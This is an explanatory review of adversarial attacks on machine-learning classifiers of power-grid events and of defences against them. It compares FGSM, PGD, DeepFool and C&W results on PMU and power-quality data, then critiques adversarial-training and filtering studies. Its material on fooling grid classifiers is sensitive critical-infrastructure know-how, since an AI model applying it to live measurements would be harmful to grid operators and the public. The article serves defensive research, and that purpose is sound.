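# Adversarial training and other defences for machine-learning classifiers of power-grid events

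## How grid event classifiers work and how they are attacked

An event classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns a stretch of electricity grid measurements to an event type, such as a line fault, capacitor switching, an oscillation or a voltage sag. Engineers train the model on recordings whose event type they know, and it then labels new recordings as they come in. Many recent classifiers are neural networks, which learn the relevant features from the data. An attacker can make these networks return the wrong label by deliberately making a small change to the input, a weakness that researchers first studied in image recognition. The altered input is called an adversarial example.

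Researchers have proposed several defences for grid classifiers, including retraining the model on adversarial examples and filtering the data before it reaches the model. How well a defence works depends on how much of the input the attacker can change and what the attacker knows about the system, so a claim that a classifier is "robust" means little unless it specifies both.

### Two kinds of input

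Work on transmission grids mostly uses phasor measurement units (PMUs), sensors that report frequency and the phasors (magnitude and angle) of voltage and current with precise time stamps. The US units in this research report 30 times a second. *Adversarial Purification for Data-Driven Power System Event Classifiers with Diffusion Models* (Cheng, Yamashita and colleagues, 2023), a study of a filtering defence, uses 12-second windows from 41 PMUs in the Western Interconnection, the synchronised grid of western North America. Each window has 360 time steps with four values per PMU at each step (active power, reactive power, voltage magnitude and frequency), for a total of 59,040 numbers. The classifier uses these to compute a confidence value for each of four classes (normal operation, voltage event, frequency event and oscillation), and the highest value gives the label. The training labels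 come from utilities' and system operators' event logs.

A power quality classifier works on a much smaller and faster signal. It looks for disturbances in the shape or size of the voltage or current waveform itself, such as sags, swells, harmonics and transients. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defense Methods for Power Quality Recognition* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the network takes a single waveform of 640 samples, recorded at 3,200 samples a second. This covers a fifth of a second, or ten cycles of a 50 Hz supply. A PMU would report six times in that period. The network chooses among 17 classes, some of which combine disturbances, such as a sag with harmonics. All the signals are simulated, with 15,000 per class generated from mathematical formulas and random noise added. Before the attacks, the target network labelled 98.46% of its test signals correctly.

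Operators want the labels so they can quickly choose the right corrective action. Protective relays, the devices that open circuit breakers automatically, already catch many voltage and frequency events, but as Cheng and colleagues point out, they do not recognise oscillations well. A forced oscillation in the United States in January 2019 drew attention to that gap. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in Transmission- and Distribution-level PMU Data* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes PMU data moving into early-warning systems and remedial action schemes, which are pre-planned automatic responses to trouble on the grid. The more automatic the response, the less chance a person has to catch a wrong label. A missed fault can leave damaged equipment in service, while a false alarm can prompt unnecessary switching. Frequent false alarms also teach operators to ignore the classifier.

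### The attacker's problem

Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters to make a loss function small. The loss is a number that grows as the predictions get worse. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the confidence that the model assigns to the correct label: at 99% confidence the loss is 0.01, and at 2% it is 3.9. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and looks for a change δ to the input x that makes the loss as large as possible:

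maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the classifier, y is the correct label and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?* (Chen, Tan and Deka, 2018), an early paper on the subject, noted that this mirrors training: the operator minimises the loss over the model's parameters, and the adversary maximises the same loss over the model's inputs. Without the budget, the attacker could replace a recording of a sag with a recording of a healthy waveform. The budget is meant to keep the altered signal so close to the original that a person would still give it the original label.

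The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change. The two most important here are the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L-infinity norm, which is the largest single change. For a change of (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) to a four-sample signal, the L2 norm is 0.05 and the L-infinity norm is 0.04. If every sample changes by the same amount, the L2 norm grows with the length of the signal while the L-infinity norm stays the same. Moving each of the 640 samples of a power quality waveform by 0.05 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.05 but an L2 norm of about 1.26. A spike of 1.26 in one sample has the same L2 norm, but anyone would notice it because it is taller than the waveform's own peak of 1. For the 59,040 numbers of a PMU window, a change of 0.05 everywhere has an L2 norm of about 12.

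This arithmetic also helps to explain why attacks work. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) considers a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the model's output shifts by εmn. The perturbation's L-infinity norm stays at ε however many inputs there are, but the shift in the output grows with n, so many changes that are each too small to notice add up to a large one. The problem extends beyond deep networks. In the same paper, a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had a 99% error rate on inputs altered in this way, though the alterations were large, at a quarter of the pixel range.

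The choice of norm is less settled for grid data than for images. Pixel values have a fixed range, so a limit on the change to each pixel has a clear meaning. Power quality signals have no definite range, and Tian and colleagues used the L2 norm because they found it hard to define the largest acceptable change to a single sample.

### Five attack algorithms

Three of the common algorithms work within a budget that the attacker sets in advance. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows whether to increase or decrease each value to raise the loss. It then moves every value by ε in that direction in a single step: δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL).

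The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps of the same kind. After each step, it clips the total change to keep it within the budget, then recomputes the gradient for the next step.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) runs a similar loop from a random starting point inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it 100,000 times on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no other attack that uses only gradients would find inputs with much higher loss. Their evidence comes from two image datasets.

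Attack budgets in the grid literature need careful reading. In their 2023 experiments, Cheng and colleagues define the attacker's problem with an L2 limit, which they set to 0.05 for FGSM. But FGSM changes every value by 0.05, which gives an L2 norm of about 12 for a PMU window of the size they use. The 0.05 is therefore the largest change to any single value.

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) look for the smallest change to the input that flips the label, with no fixed limit on its size. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) introduced DeepFool, which treats the classifier as linear around the current input, steps to the nearest boundary with another class, and repeats until the label changes. The method is greedy and may miss the smallest change.

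The C&W attack, from Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), searches for an adversarial change by solving a single optimisation problem. It minimises the squared L2 size of the change plus a constant times a penalty for how far the wrong class's raw score is below the highest of the others. It usually takes more computation than FGSM and is usually stronger. Tian and colleagues did not use it on power quality signals because its original form assumes inputs with a fixed range, but the Riverside group ran it on PMU data in 2023.

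The two families can differ greatly in how large a change they need to fool a network. Tian and colleagues compared FGSM with a signal-specific attack that they adapted from DeepFool. To make the network mislabel 88% of signals, FGSM needed a change whose L2 norm was 77% of the signal's own, which is plainly visible on a plot. The DeepFool-type attack fooled it on 98% of signals with a change of 0.5%. The random noise in their simulated signals, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, is about 3% of the signal's norm, so the network already tolerated noise roughly six times as large as the change that fooled it. Testing it only with FGSM on a small budget would have made it seem far more robust than it was.

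### What the attacker knows, and how to score a test

All of these attacks happen after training, when the attacker alters live data on its way to the classifier, for instance by intercepting traffic on the utility's communication network. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters, perhaps through an insider or a database intrusion, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge but can send inputs to the model and learn from its outputs. Another black-box method is the transfer attack, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, computes adversarial examples against it, and relies on some of them fooling the real model too.

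Chen and colleagues tried a transfer attack on a small power quality classifier with four classes and 200 simulated signals in each. The classifier's accuracy fell from 97.5% on unaltered test signals to 67.5% after they used gradients from their own substitute model to alter 40% of the samples in each signal.

How well adversarial examples transfer varies greatly with the kind of attack. Tian and colleagues gave the attacker 5% to 20% of the training data. Their signal-specific perturbations fooled the network on 98% of signals in the white-box setting, but on only 3.5% to 5.3% when computed on a substitute model. They also built a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern that the attacker prepares once and adds to any signal. It was about five times larger than the signal-specific perturbations, at 2.6% of the signal's norm, and its success rate on transfer was 73% to 76%. Signal-specific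 perturbations probably transfer poorly because a smallest-change attack stops just past one model's boundary, and another model's boundary is slightly different.

A defence can be tested with static or adaptive attacks. In a static attack, the experimenter computes adversarial examples against the undefended model, or a copy of it, and replays them against the defended one. In an adaptive attack, the experimenter computes them with knowledge of the whole defended system, including any filter or detector. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, examples computed against one undefended network failed about 95% of the time on another, even when the two had the same architecture. A defence that only shifts the model's boundaries slightly could therefore do very well against replayed DeepFool-type examples without making the classifier any harder to fool with new ones.

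Clean accuracy is the share of untampered data that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked data it labels correctly, and it always refers to a particular attack and budget. For that budget, it can overstate security but never understate it, because a stronger attack might succeed where the tested one failed. Mądry and colleagues likewise noted that one can never be certain that a given attack has found the worst input.

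A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated distance of the input, called the certified radius, will change the predicted label. For a correctly classified input, the distance to the nearest error lies between the certified radius and the size of the smallest successful attack found so far. When these are far apart, there is a wide range of perturbation sizes at which nobody knows whether an attack could succeed.

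### The 2022 Riverside study

The most direct measurement of the problem on real PMU data comes from a 2022 conference paper from the University of California, Riverside (UCR), *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Network-based Power System Event Classification Models*. Cheng, Yamashita and Yu attacked classifiers for both large US interconnections. The eastern dataset has 179 PMUs and 1,147 labelled windows, and the western one has 41 PMUs and 1,204 windows. Each window lasts 12 seconds and has the four channels described above, so an eastern window holds about 258,000 numbers. The classes are quite unbalanced. The eastern set has 825 line events and only 84 generator events, while the western set has only 99 windows of normal operation. They held back a fifth of each dataset for testing, or roughly 230 to 240 windows.

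They trained four versions of ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network originally designed for images. The first was the plain network. The second added a sorting step that places strongly correlated PMUs next to each other in the input, since convolutions work on neighbouring values. The third added a training penalty that controls how much information about the input reaches the last hidden layer. The fourth, the group's best existing design, had both additions.

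Under FGSM, the accuracy of all four classifiers fell below 50% by the time the budget ε reached 0.1. Always answering "line event" would be right for about 72% of windows in the eastern data. The table gives the average L2 norm that each attack needed to make the classifier mislabel half of the windows. Its last column gives the smallest successful change as a share of the window's norm, averaged over windows. Cheng and colleagues took this measure from the DeepFool paper. Each cell lists the eastern value, then the western value.

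| Classifier | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Average smallest change, relative to the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-50 | 5.95 / 5.92 | 5.37 / 4.93 | 2.69 / 3.05 | 0.99% / 2.21% |
| With PMU sorting | 10.61 / 7.89 | 8.96 / 6.59 | 4.97 / 3.96 | 1.37% / 2.49% |
| With information penalty | 13.76 / 15.06 | 6.91 / 7.94 | 3.54 / 4.83 | 1.94% / 3.47% |
| With both | 27.34 / 17.95 | 13.24 / 8.26 | 6.86 / 5.17 | 2.45% / 3.85% |

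Both additions helped, but the apparent benefit depends on the attack. On the eastern data, FGSM needed a change 4.6 times as large to fool the full design as to fool the plain network, while DeepFool needed one about 2.6 times as large. Testing with FGSM alone would have considerably overstated the improvement.

The eastern classifiers were also more fragile than the western ones in relative terms. This fits Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about the number of inputs, since an eastern window has more than four times as many values for the attacker to adjust. The two datasets differ in other ways, including their mix of events, so the comparison is only suggestive.

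The researchers' conclusion that a perturbation smaller than 4% of the sample's norm will make these classifiers "completely useless" is somewhat too strong, because the percentages are averages of the smallest change needed for each window, and some windows need more. The example they illustrate is unusually easy. The full design had labelled a window as normal operation with 99.49% confidence, and DeepFool made it label the window a "generator event" with 67.75% confidence. The perturbation had a norm of 0.53, which is 0.2% of the window's norm of 242.98 and about 18 times smaller than the western average for the same design.

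The size of the change an attacker needs also depends on the label they want. The researchers used a version of BIM that steers the classifier towards a chosen class, and measured the average L2 change for each pair of classes on the western data. Passing off normal operation as an oscillation took a change of 3.16, and hiding an oscillation as normal operation took 3.20. Hiding a voltage event as normal operation took 9.05, nearly three times as much and the most of any pair. They attribute this to the sharp impulses that voltage events leave in the data. Some of these averages must rest on few windows, because normal operation and oscillations are rare in the dataset.

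The 2022 study did not include C&W. Cheng and colleagues tested it in 2023 against the same classifier design, using a larger western dataset of 2,468 windows. C&W reduced the classifier's F1 score (a measure that combines missed events and false alarms) from 96.7% to 8.5%. FGSM, at the budget they chose, reduced it only to 51.3%.

All of the 2022 attacks were white-box. The group has since studied attackers with less knowledge. *A Hybrid Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Power System Event Classifiers* (Cheng, Yamashita and colleagues, 2024) covers attacks that query the classifier, and *Enhancing Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Power System Event Classifiers via Transferability* (Cheng, Yu and Follum, 2025) covers attacks that transfer from one model to another. The 2022 attacks also assume control over the data from every PMU in the window. An intruder who had reached only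 a few substations could alter far fewer values and would probably need to change each one more.

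## Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels, so that it learns to give the right answer despite the attacker's changes. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024), a paper on a rival defence for image classifiers, calls it the most popular defence against adversarial attacks. Researchers have tried it on grid event classifiers since 2019. Their studies differ in how they produced the adversarial examples for training and how they attacked the trained classifier, and the results are hard to interpret without knowing both.

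### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that keep the average loss small over the recorded events. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss small even after an attacker has altered each event as harmfully as the budget allows:

minimise over θ the average, over all events (x, y), of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The attacker tries to solve the maximisation inside the brackets, using methods such as FGSM and PGD, and the operator tries to solve the minimisation outside them. Goodfellow and colleagues trained image classifiers on FGSM examples in 2014, and Mądry and colleagues later based their method on the full objective, with PGD as the attack.

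Solving the inner problem exactly is impractical for a large network, so trainers approximate it. For each small batch of events, they hold the parameters fixed and run an attack to find a harmful change to each event. They then adjust the parameters as in ordinary training, but to reduce the loss on the altered events. This moves the boundaries between the classes, and the changes that did the most harm before may now do very little, so the next batch needs newly computed changes. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) describes adversarial training as training on adversarial examples "created during every weight update".

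The robustness gained from adversarial training depends on the strength of the attack used in training. If PGD misses the worst change to an event's data, training reduces a loss smaller than the true worst case, and a better attack may later find that change. Adversarial training therefore provides no certificate of robustness, however well it works in tests.

### One fixed set or new examples at every step

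Recomputing the examples with a ten-step gradient attack adds ten forward and backward passes through the network to every training step, so training takes roughly eleven times as long. It is much faster to attack the finished classifier once, add the resulting examples to the training data and retrain.

Ozdagli, Barreto and Koutsoukos (2020) call this less computationally demanding approach one-shot training in *@PAD*, a Vanderbilt University study of attacks that disable sensors. They distinguish it from iterative training, which computes new examples at the start of each batch or each pass through the data. They also describe an intermediate method, in which the trainer attacks the retrained network, trains another network on the results, and repeats the process until performance stops changing. Their experiments used only one-shot training, as did the two other main grid studies, by Niazazari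 and Livani and by Tian and colleagues.

One-shot training solves an easier problem than the min-max objective. The fixed set contains changes that fooled the old model, and the new model only has to label those correctly. A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a classifier receives two numbers for each event and computes the score

s = x₁ + c·x₂

The model labels an event a fault if its score is positive and normal if its score is negative. Faults lie at (1, 0.2) and normal events at (−1, −0.2). In the original model, c = 5. An attacker who can change each number by up to 0.4 can move a fault to (0.6, −0.2), where the score is −0.4, so the model labels it normal. The attacker can likewise move a normal event to (−0.6, 0.2), which the model labels a fault.

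An engineer now adds both altered points to the training data, with their correct labels, and retrains. Any value of c between −5 and 3 labels all four points correctly, but only values between −1 and 3 withstand every change of up to 0.4. Retraining might produce c = 0, which ignores the fragile second number and is robust. It might also produce c = −2, in which case a new attack that moves the fault to (0.6, 0.6) lowers its score to −0.6. Both models give every training point a score with the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 0.6, so the fixed set provides little reason to prefer one to the other. Recomputing the examples would reveal the problem, because the next batch would contain the point (0.6, 0.6).

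The model with c = −2 gives the old attacked fault a score of 1.0 and the untouched fault only 0.6, so the old perturbation has become a clue to the correct label. This can also happen in a large network. Attacks such as FGSM use the correct label to choose the direction of each change, so the changes carry information about that label, and a network trained on them for long enough can learn to use it. The network may then be more accurate on attacked data than on clean data. That higher figure would overstate worst-case accuracy, which can never exceed clean accuracy because the attacker can always leave the input unchanged.

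Even with recomputed examples, the model still trains against only one kind of attack with one budget, so a different kind may get through. *NADD* (2026), another paper on filtering defences, notes that adversarial training works well against perturbations in the training set but less well against unseen attacks.

### Retraining against transferred attacks

In *Attack on Grid Event Cause Analysis*, Niazazari and Livani (2019) retrained a classifier of transmission grid events and tested it against an attacker who had no access to its parameters. They simulated a standard test grid with nine buses (the points where lines, generators and loads connect) on a real-time digital simulator. Recorders at three of the buses measured the voltage 20,000 times a second for two cycles, or about 34 milliseconds. The researchers combined the three phases into one signal of 680 samples per bus and scaled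 the values to between 0 and 1.

The 1,344 simulated events fall into three classes: 576 switchings of a line into service, 192 switchings of a capacitor bank and 576 faults. The classifier was a small neural network with one convolutional layer. After training on 940 events, it misclassified one of 204 others, an accuracy of 99.5%.

The attacker had the remaining 200 events, used 150 of them to train a substitute network, and computed FGSM examples against it. At a budget of 0.07, these examples fooled the original classifier 76% of the time. The attacks succeeded about as often against the original as against the substitute, so Niazazari and Livani concluded that the substitute approximated the original's decision boundaries well.

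To defend the classifier, the researchers generated an adversarial version of each of the 940 training events and retrained it on all 1,880. When tested on examples from the attacker's substitute, the retrained classifier mislabelled only about 5%, even at a budget of 0.3. A change of that size shifts every sample by nearly a third of the voltage range, and the researchers expect a utility's bad-data detector, which screens out implausible measurements, to catch it easily.

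This is a large improvement against an attacker who keeps using the old substitute. It is weaker evidence of how the classifier would perform if the attacker also trained a new substitute on adversarial examples, or obtained the retrained classifier's gradients. The paper does not specify which network produced the training examples. Even if the original classifier produced them, they probably resembled the attacker's examples, because the original classifier and the substitute had similar boundaries. The retrained classifier may have learned to recognise FGSM's pattern of equal upward and downward steps, which becomes more conspicuous as the budget grows.

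Niazazari and Livani do not report accuracy on clean data after retraining. It can't be inferred from the 5% error rate on attacked events, because a retrained model can do better on attacked data than on clean data, as the model with c = −2 does under the old attack in the two-number example. They also do not state the budget for the training examples, so it is unclear whether 0.3 was a larger attack than any in the training set.

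Niazazari and Livani attacked the retrained classifier only with FGSM and left C&W and DeepFool to future work. They had found that an attacker who altered data from only one or two of the three locations was less successful against the original classifier. They did not repeat that test after retraining, although partial access is probably more realistic.

### Retraining a power quality classifier

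Tian and colleagues worked with far more data and also reported clean accuracy. They ran their DeepFool-type attack against their network for 17 classes of power quality signal, using all the training and test signals. They then trained the network for up to ten more epochs, or passes through the data, on a mixture of normal and attacked training signals. The attacked signals stayed the same in every epoch.

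| Extra epochs | Accuracy on clean test signals | Accuracy on attacked test signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.46% | 2.09% |
| 1 | 91.08% ± 11.33 | 90.06% ± 10.12 |
| 10 | 83.14% ± 8.29 | 93.26% ± 5.52 |

One extra epoch produced nearly all of the gain on attacked signals. The other nine raised results on attacked signals by about 3 points and lowered them on clean signals by about 8. The paper's text gives slightly different figures for ten epochs, 94.09% on attacked signals and 81.34% on clean ones, without explaining the difference. Both pairs of figures are well within the spreads in the table.

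After ten epochs, the network was about 10 points more accurate on attacked signals than on clean ones, as expected when a network has learned to use a fixed attack's changes to classify signals. It had probably learned something about how this attack changes a waveform, which carried over to test signals attacked in the same way. It had not simply memorised individual signals, because its accuracy on the attacked training signals (93.15%) was almost the same as on the attacked test signals.

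The large spreads complicate the comparison with the original 98.46%. If they are standard deviations, a mean of 91.08% with a spread of 11.33 suggests that most runs did well and a few did very badly, since no run can exceed 100%. Ordinary training was also unreliable. When Tian and colleagues trained the network ten times on clean data alone, test accuracy averaged 92.01%, so the network they chose as their target was unusually good. Some of the drop in clean accuracy may therefore come from further training of an unstable network rather than from the adversarial examples. They also trained the target for ten more epochs on the original data, which could have shown how much of the drop came from further training alone, but the accuracy table has no row for this test.

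#### Attacking the retrained networks again

The accuracy figures for attacked signals all come from examples computed against the original network. In a separate test, Tian and colleagues ran the DeepFool-type attack directly on the retrained networks and measured the average size of the change needed to fool them. After three epochs of retraining, that size had tripled.

This is better evidence of a real improvement, because the attack targeted the new decision boundaries. But the original change to the signal was very small. A typical signal has an L2 norm of 18, and the original attack moved it by 0.5% of that, or 0.09. Tripling the change makes it 1.5%, or 0.27.

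Even after retraining, the average attack needed to change the signal by less than half as much as measurement noise does. The noise in the simulated signals has a norm of 0.57, or 3.2% of the signal's norm, because at 30 decibels the signal has 1,000 times the power of the noise, and the norm grows with the square root of the power. If the attacker spread the change evenly over the 640 samples, each would change by about 0.01, or 1% of the waveform's peak.

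The network tolerates the larger noise because random noise is spread across many directions. A signal with 640 samples can change in 640 independent directions, so noise with a norm of 0.57 typically contributes only about 0.02 (0.57 divided by the square root of 640) in any one of them. The attacker's change has a norm of only 0.27, but all of it is in a direction that leads to a wrong label. Training on noisy signals therefore does not protect the network from a smaller deliberate change.

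#### The choice of attack for retraining

Retraining can also make a classifier easier to fool. When Tian and colleagues retrained with FGSM examples at a budget of 0.5 instead, the DeepFool-type attack could need a smaller change than it did before retraining. They attribute this to the size of the FGSM perturbations. Shifting every sample by half the waveform's peak may hide the features that distinguish one disturbance from another, so the network learns to label signals that no longer show those features.

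They probably used a fixed set at least partly to save computing time, though they do not say so. Their DeepFool-type attack took 0.22 seconds per signal, so recomputing the set from about 191,000 training signals, one at a time, would have taken nearly 12 hours per epoch, or about five days for ten epochs. FGSM would have needed less than 40 minutes per epoch, but it produced the wrong kind of example at the budget they chose.

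There is little evidence on whether the retrained network resists the universal perturbation, the single fixed pattern that transferred between networks about three times in four. Tian and colleagues plotted the network's internal features for 1,000 signals carrying this perturbation and found that a signal's five nearest neighbours belonged to the same class 57.78% of the time, compared with 87.78% for clean signals in the ordinary network. They consider the plot an improvement and suggest that training on one attack may help against others. An accuracy figure would have tested this more directly. Such a test matters because the universal perturbation is the more practical option for an attacker without access to the model.

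### Replayed and fresh attacks on the same classifier

Ozdagli and colleagues compared old and new attacks on the same retrained classifiers and found a very large difference. Their classifier separates cyberattacks on a small transmission system from ordinary conditions, which include normal operation, short circuits and line maintenance. Each record has 128 features: 29 measurements from each of four PMUs and 12 columns of log data.

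The attacker in this study can only block readings, not falsify them, and the control room records each blocked reading as zero. The budget K is the number of readings the attacker can block, and the researchers tested values of 1, 3 and 6. They call these readings sensors, but each is a single feature. Disabling a whole PMU would remove 29 features, so even a budget of 6 is much smaller than the loss of one PMU.

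The attack marks each feature j with a number αⱼ, which is 1 if the attacker blocks that reading and 0 if he leaves it alone. It then solves

maximise [1 − y·F(x ∘ (1 − α))]₊ over α, subject to α₁ + … + α₁₂₈ ≤ K

F is the classifier's output, y is +1 for a cyberattack, and the circle multiplies the two lists entry by entry, which sets the blocked readings to zero. The plus sign means that any negative result counts as zero. Because each feature is either present or absent, the researchers could not follow a gradient in small steps, so they used integer programming.

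They could do this because the network had only one layer of five hidden neurons. Each neuron either outputs zero or passes on its weighted input. Once the active neurons are fixed, the network is linear, and a standard solver can find the best readings to block. Five neurons have 32 possible on-off combinations, and the search goes through them until it finds a set of readings that, when blocked, makes the network label the cyberattack as normal. If no combination yields one, then in principle no such set exists within the budget. The remaining accuracy should therefore be close to the true worst case, whereas a gradient attack could have missed such a set. The method does not scale, since a layer of 30 neurons would have more than a billion combinations.

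For the defence, Ozdagli and colleagues attacked the training data once, using the original network, and trained a new network on a mixture of 75% attacked and 25% original data. They did this separately for each budget.

| Test accuracy | 1 reading blocked | 3 readings blocked | 6 readings blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network under attack | 31.08% | 16.29% | 12.77% |
| Retrained network, clean data | 81.89% | 82.69% | 80.78% |
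| Retrained network, fresh attack | 39.23% | 26.05% | 19.51% |

Against fresh attacks, computed for the retrained network, that network was 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate than the original. With one reading blocked, it still labelled 508 of the 774 cyberattacks in the test set as normal. Its accuracy was about 80% against the old attacks, computed for the original network, so that test alone would have suggested that the defence restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. Ozdagli and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement was limited and suggest that iterative training might do better. Finding attacks for the whole training set took them less than three minutes, so a hundred rounds would have taken about five hours.

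Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy only slightly, but the baseline is uncertain. The paper gives the original network's clean test accuracy as 83.23%, while its table of correct and incorrect labels gives 82.0%. Compared with the second figure, the network retrained for one blocked reading lost almost no accuracy. Neither figure is much higher than the 78% that a model would score by always answering "cyberattack", because 78% of the test records are cyberattacks.

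The data is difficult to classify. *Stop Early, Stay Simple* (2026) uses a benchmark of 78,377 samples with the same grouping of 128 features, apparently the full version of the data from which Ozdagli and colleagues took their subset. None of its models exceeded a macro-F1 of 0.45 when tested on whole data files kept out of training. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five labels, where 1 is perfect. According to the paper, the false data injected by the attackers imitates real faults, which makes the two hard to separate. The Vanderbilt study has only two labels, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the low scores are a reason to doubt that the Vanderbilt classifier would reach 82% on recordings from new files.

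The gap between replayed and fresh attacks is less likely to depend on data quality, because both tests used the same events and the same retrained networks. It may still differ in size for other classifiers. A network with five hidden neurons has limited capacity to fit clean and attacked data together, and deleting readings is a different kind of attack from shifting each value slightly.

### Later studies

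Comparing fixed and recomputed adversarial examples on the same event classifier would show how much of this gap iterative training can close. Ingle and Pawale (2024) claim to have made this comparison for power quality disturbances in *Enhancing Model Robustness and Accuracy Against Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Input Training*. They report that a CNN-LSTM, a network that combines convolutional layers with a memory for sequences, reached 85% accuracy on attacked data with examples generated during training, against 75% with a set prepared in advance.

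These figures are not usable evidence. The experiments use MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, as a stand-in for power quality signals, so the results contain no information about grid measurements. It is also unclear whether the figures were measured. Before presenting results for six attacks, the paper states that "we will hypothesize performance metrics for illustration", and the hypothesised FGSM result, an increase from 60% to 85%, is identical to the headline result. Elsewhere, the paper gives the undefended network's accuracy on attacked data as 30%.

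Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Resilient Fault Diagnosis Methodology in Inverter-Based Resource-Dominated Microgrids with Single-Point Measurement*, use a more elaborate form of adversarial training. Their classifier monitors a simulated microgrid, which is a small local power network. The microgrid has four inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to an alternating-current supply. The classifier uses voltage and power measured at a single point to identify whether the system is healthy or which of 24 electronic switches has failed. The dataset has 5,600 samples, a fifth of which are used for testing.

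Training goes well beyond retraining once on a fixed set. It includes PGD examples with a budget of 0.1 and moves from easier attacks to harder ones. The trainer also stores earlier attacks and mixes them back in, presumably so that the network stays resistant to them, and gives extra weight to the hardest 20% of examples.

The tests, however, use no attack that is optimised against the classifier. Wang and colleagues add a constant offset of 10%, add random noise of 5%, replace a fifth of the samples with old values, or replay earlier recordings. Accuracy under these conditions ranges from 92.8% to 96.6%, compared with 96.7% on clean data. Their baseline, an ordinary tree-based model, scores 93.7% on clean data and 93.3% with the offset, so an offset of that size is a very weak attack. Replacing samples with old values is more demanding and lowers the baseline's accuracy to 83.9%.

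It is also unclear how much the adversarial training contributed. Wang and colleagues report accuracy without the extra weight on hard examples, and without the special features they compute from the signals, but not without the adversarial training. The classifier might have been nearly as accurate under these disturbances without being trained on PGD examples.

Researchers have also applied adversarial training to models that protect relays from false data. A line current differential relay compares the currents at the two ends of a line and trips the breakers if the currents do not match, so an attacker who falsifies one measurement can make it disconnect a healthy line. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Detection in Differential Relays* (2025) studies deep-learning models designed to detect such false measurements. Adversarial attacks on some of the models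 succeeded more than 99.7% of the time. The study reports that adversarial training made the models significantly more resistant "without compromising fault detection accuracy". That would be a better result than Tian and colleagues achieved, though separating real faults from false data is a simpler task than choosing among 17 types of disturbance.

Other recent work on "robust" fault classifiers often concerns problems other than deliberate changes to the data. *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization* (Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues, 2025), for example, examines missing, noisy and degraded sensor data. This matters for everyday operation, but the power quality experiments showed that good results on random noise are weak evidence of robustness to deliberate changes.

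*QSTAformer* (2025) offers a more useful test design from a related task. It presents a model that uses PMU data to assess whether the grid's voltage will remain stable after a disturbance. The paper tests PGD, C&W and a multi-step variant of FGSM on the voltage magnitudes, keeping the changes within the range of error that the PMU standard describes as typical. It considers both an attacker with full access to the gradients and one with limited knowledge, and reports accuracy with and without the attack for each perturbation size. The same procedure would have supplied the missing clean accuracy for Niazazari and Livani's retrained classifier and shown whether its 5% error rate holds under an attack that uses the retrained model's gradients.

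## Removing perturbations from the input

Purification processes the measurements before they reach the classifier, to remove any perturbation an attacker may have added. Cheng and colleagues see two advantages over adversarial training: nobody has to retrain the classifier, and the processing does not depend on which attack produced the perturbation. However, a grid event is itself a departure from normal measurements, so a filter strong enough to remove every perturbation may also remove the event. Their 2023 study tested four existing filters and a new method based on a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise from data.

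### Four existing filters

A filter can separate a perturbation from real data only if the two differ. Each of the four filters relies on a different assumption about that difference.

Feature squeezing has two parts. Bit-depth reduction rounds each measurement to a coarser scale and is meant for attacks that make small changes to many values. Spatial smoothing replaces each value with the average of its neighbours and is meant for attacks that make large changes to a few values. Rounding can make a perturbation larger. If the scale has steps of 0.2 and the attacker raises every value by 0.05, about three quarters of the values still round to the same number, but the rest round to the next step and change by 0.2. The L2 norm of the whole perturbation doubles as a result.

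The low-pass filter is meant to remove perturbations that act as high-frequency noise on top of a slower signal. Cheng and colleagues used a tenth-order Butterworth filter, a standard design with a fairly sharp cut-off, which they set at 10 Hz. Data sampled thirty times a second can only represent frequencies up to 15 Hz, so the filter removes the top third of the range. If a perturbation's energy were spread evenly over that range, two thirds of the energy would pass through, and the perturbation would keep about 82% of its L2 norm.

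Truncated singular value decomposition (SVD) looks for patterns that the PMUs share. It takes one channel, such as voltage magnitude, as a matrix M with 360 rows for the time steps and 41 columns for the PMUs, and writes it as a sum:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ₄₁u₄₁v₄₁ᵀ

In each term, u is a pattern over time, v gives the strength of that pattern at each PMU, and σ is the size of the term. The filter keeps the largest terms and drops the rest. Many PMUs on a synchronised grid respond to the same event, so a few terms describe most of the real data, but a perturbation that varies independently between PMUs is spread over all 41 terms. Cheng and colleagues do not state how many terms they kept. If they kept five, a random perturbation would retain a little over a third of its norm. SVD can also remove slow changes that a low-pass filter lets through, if the attacker has not coordinated them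 across the PMUs.

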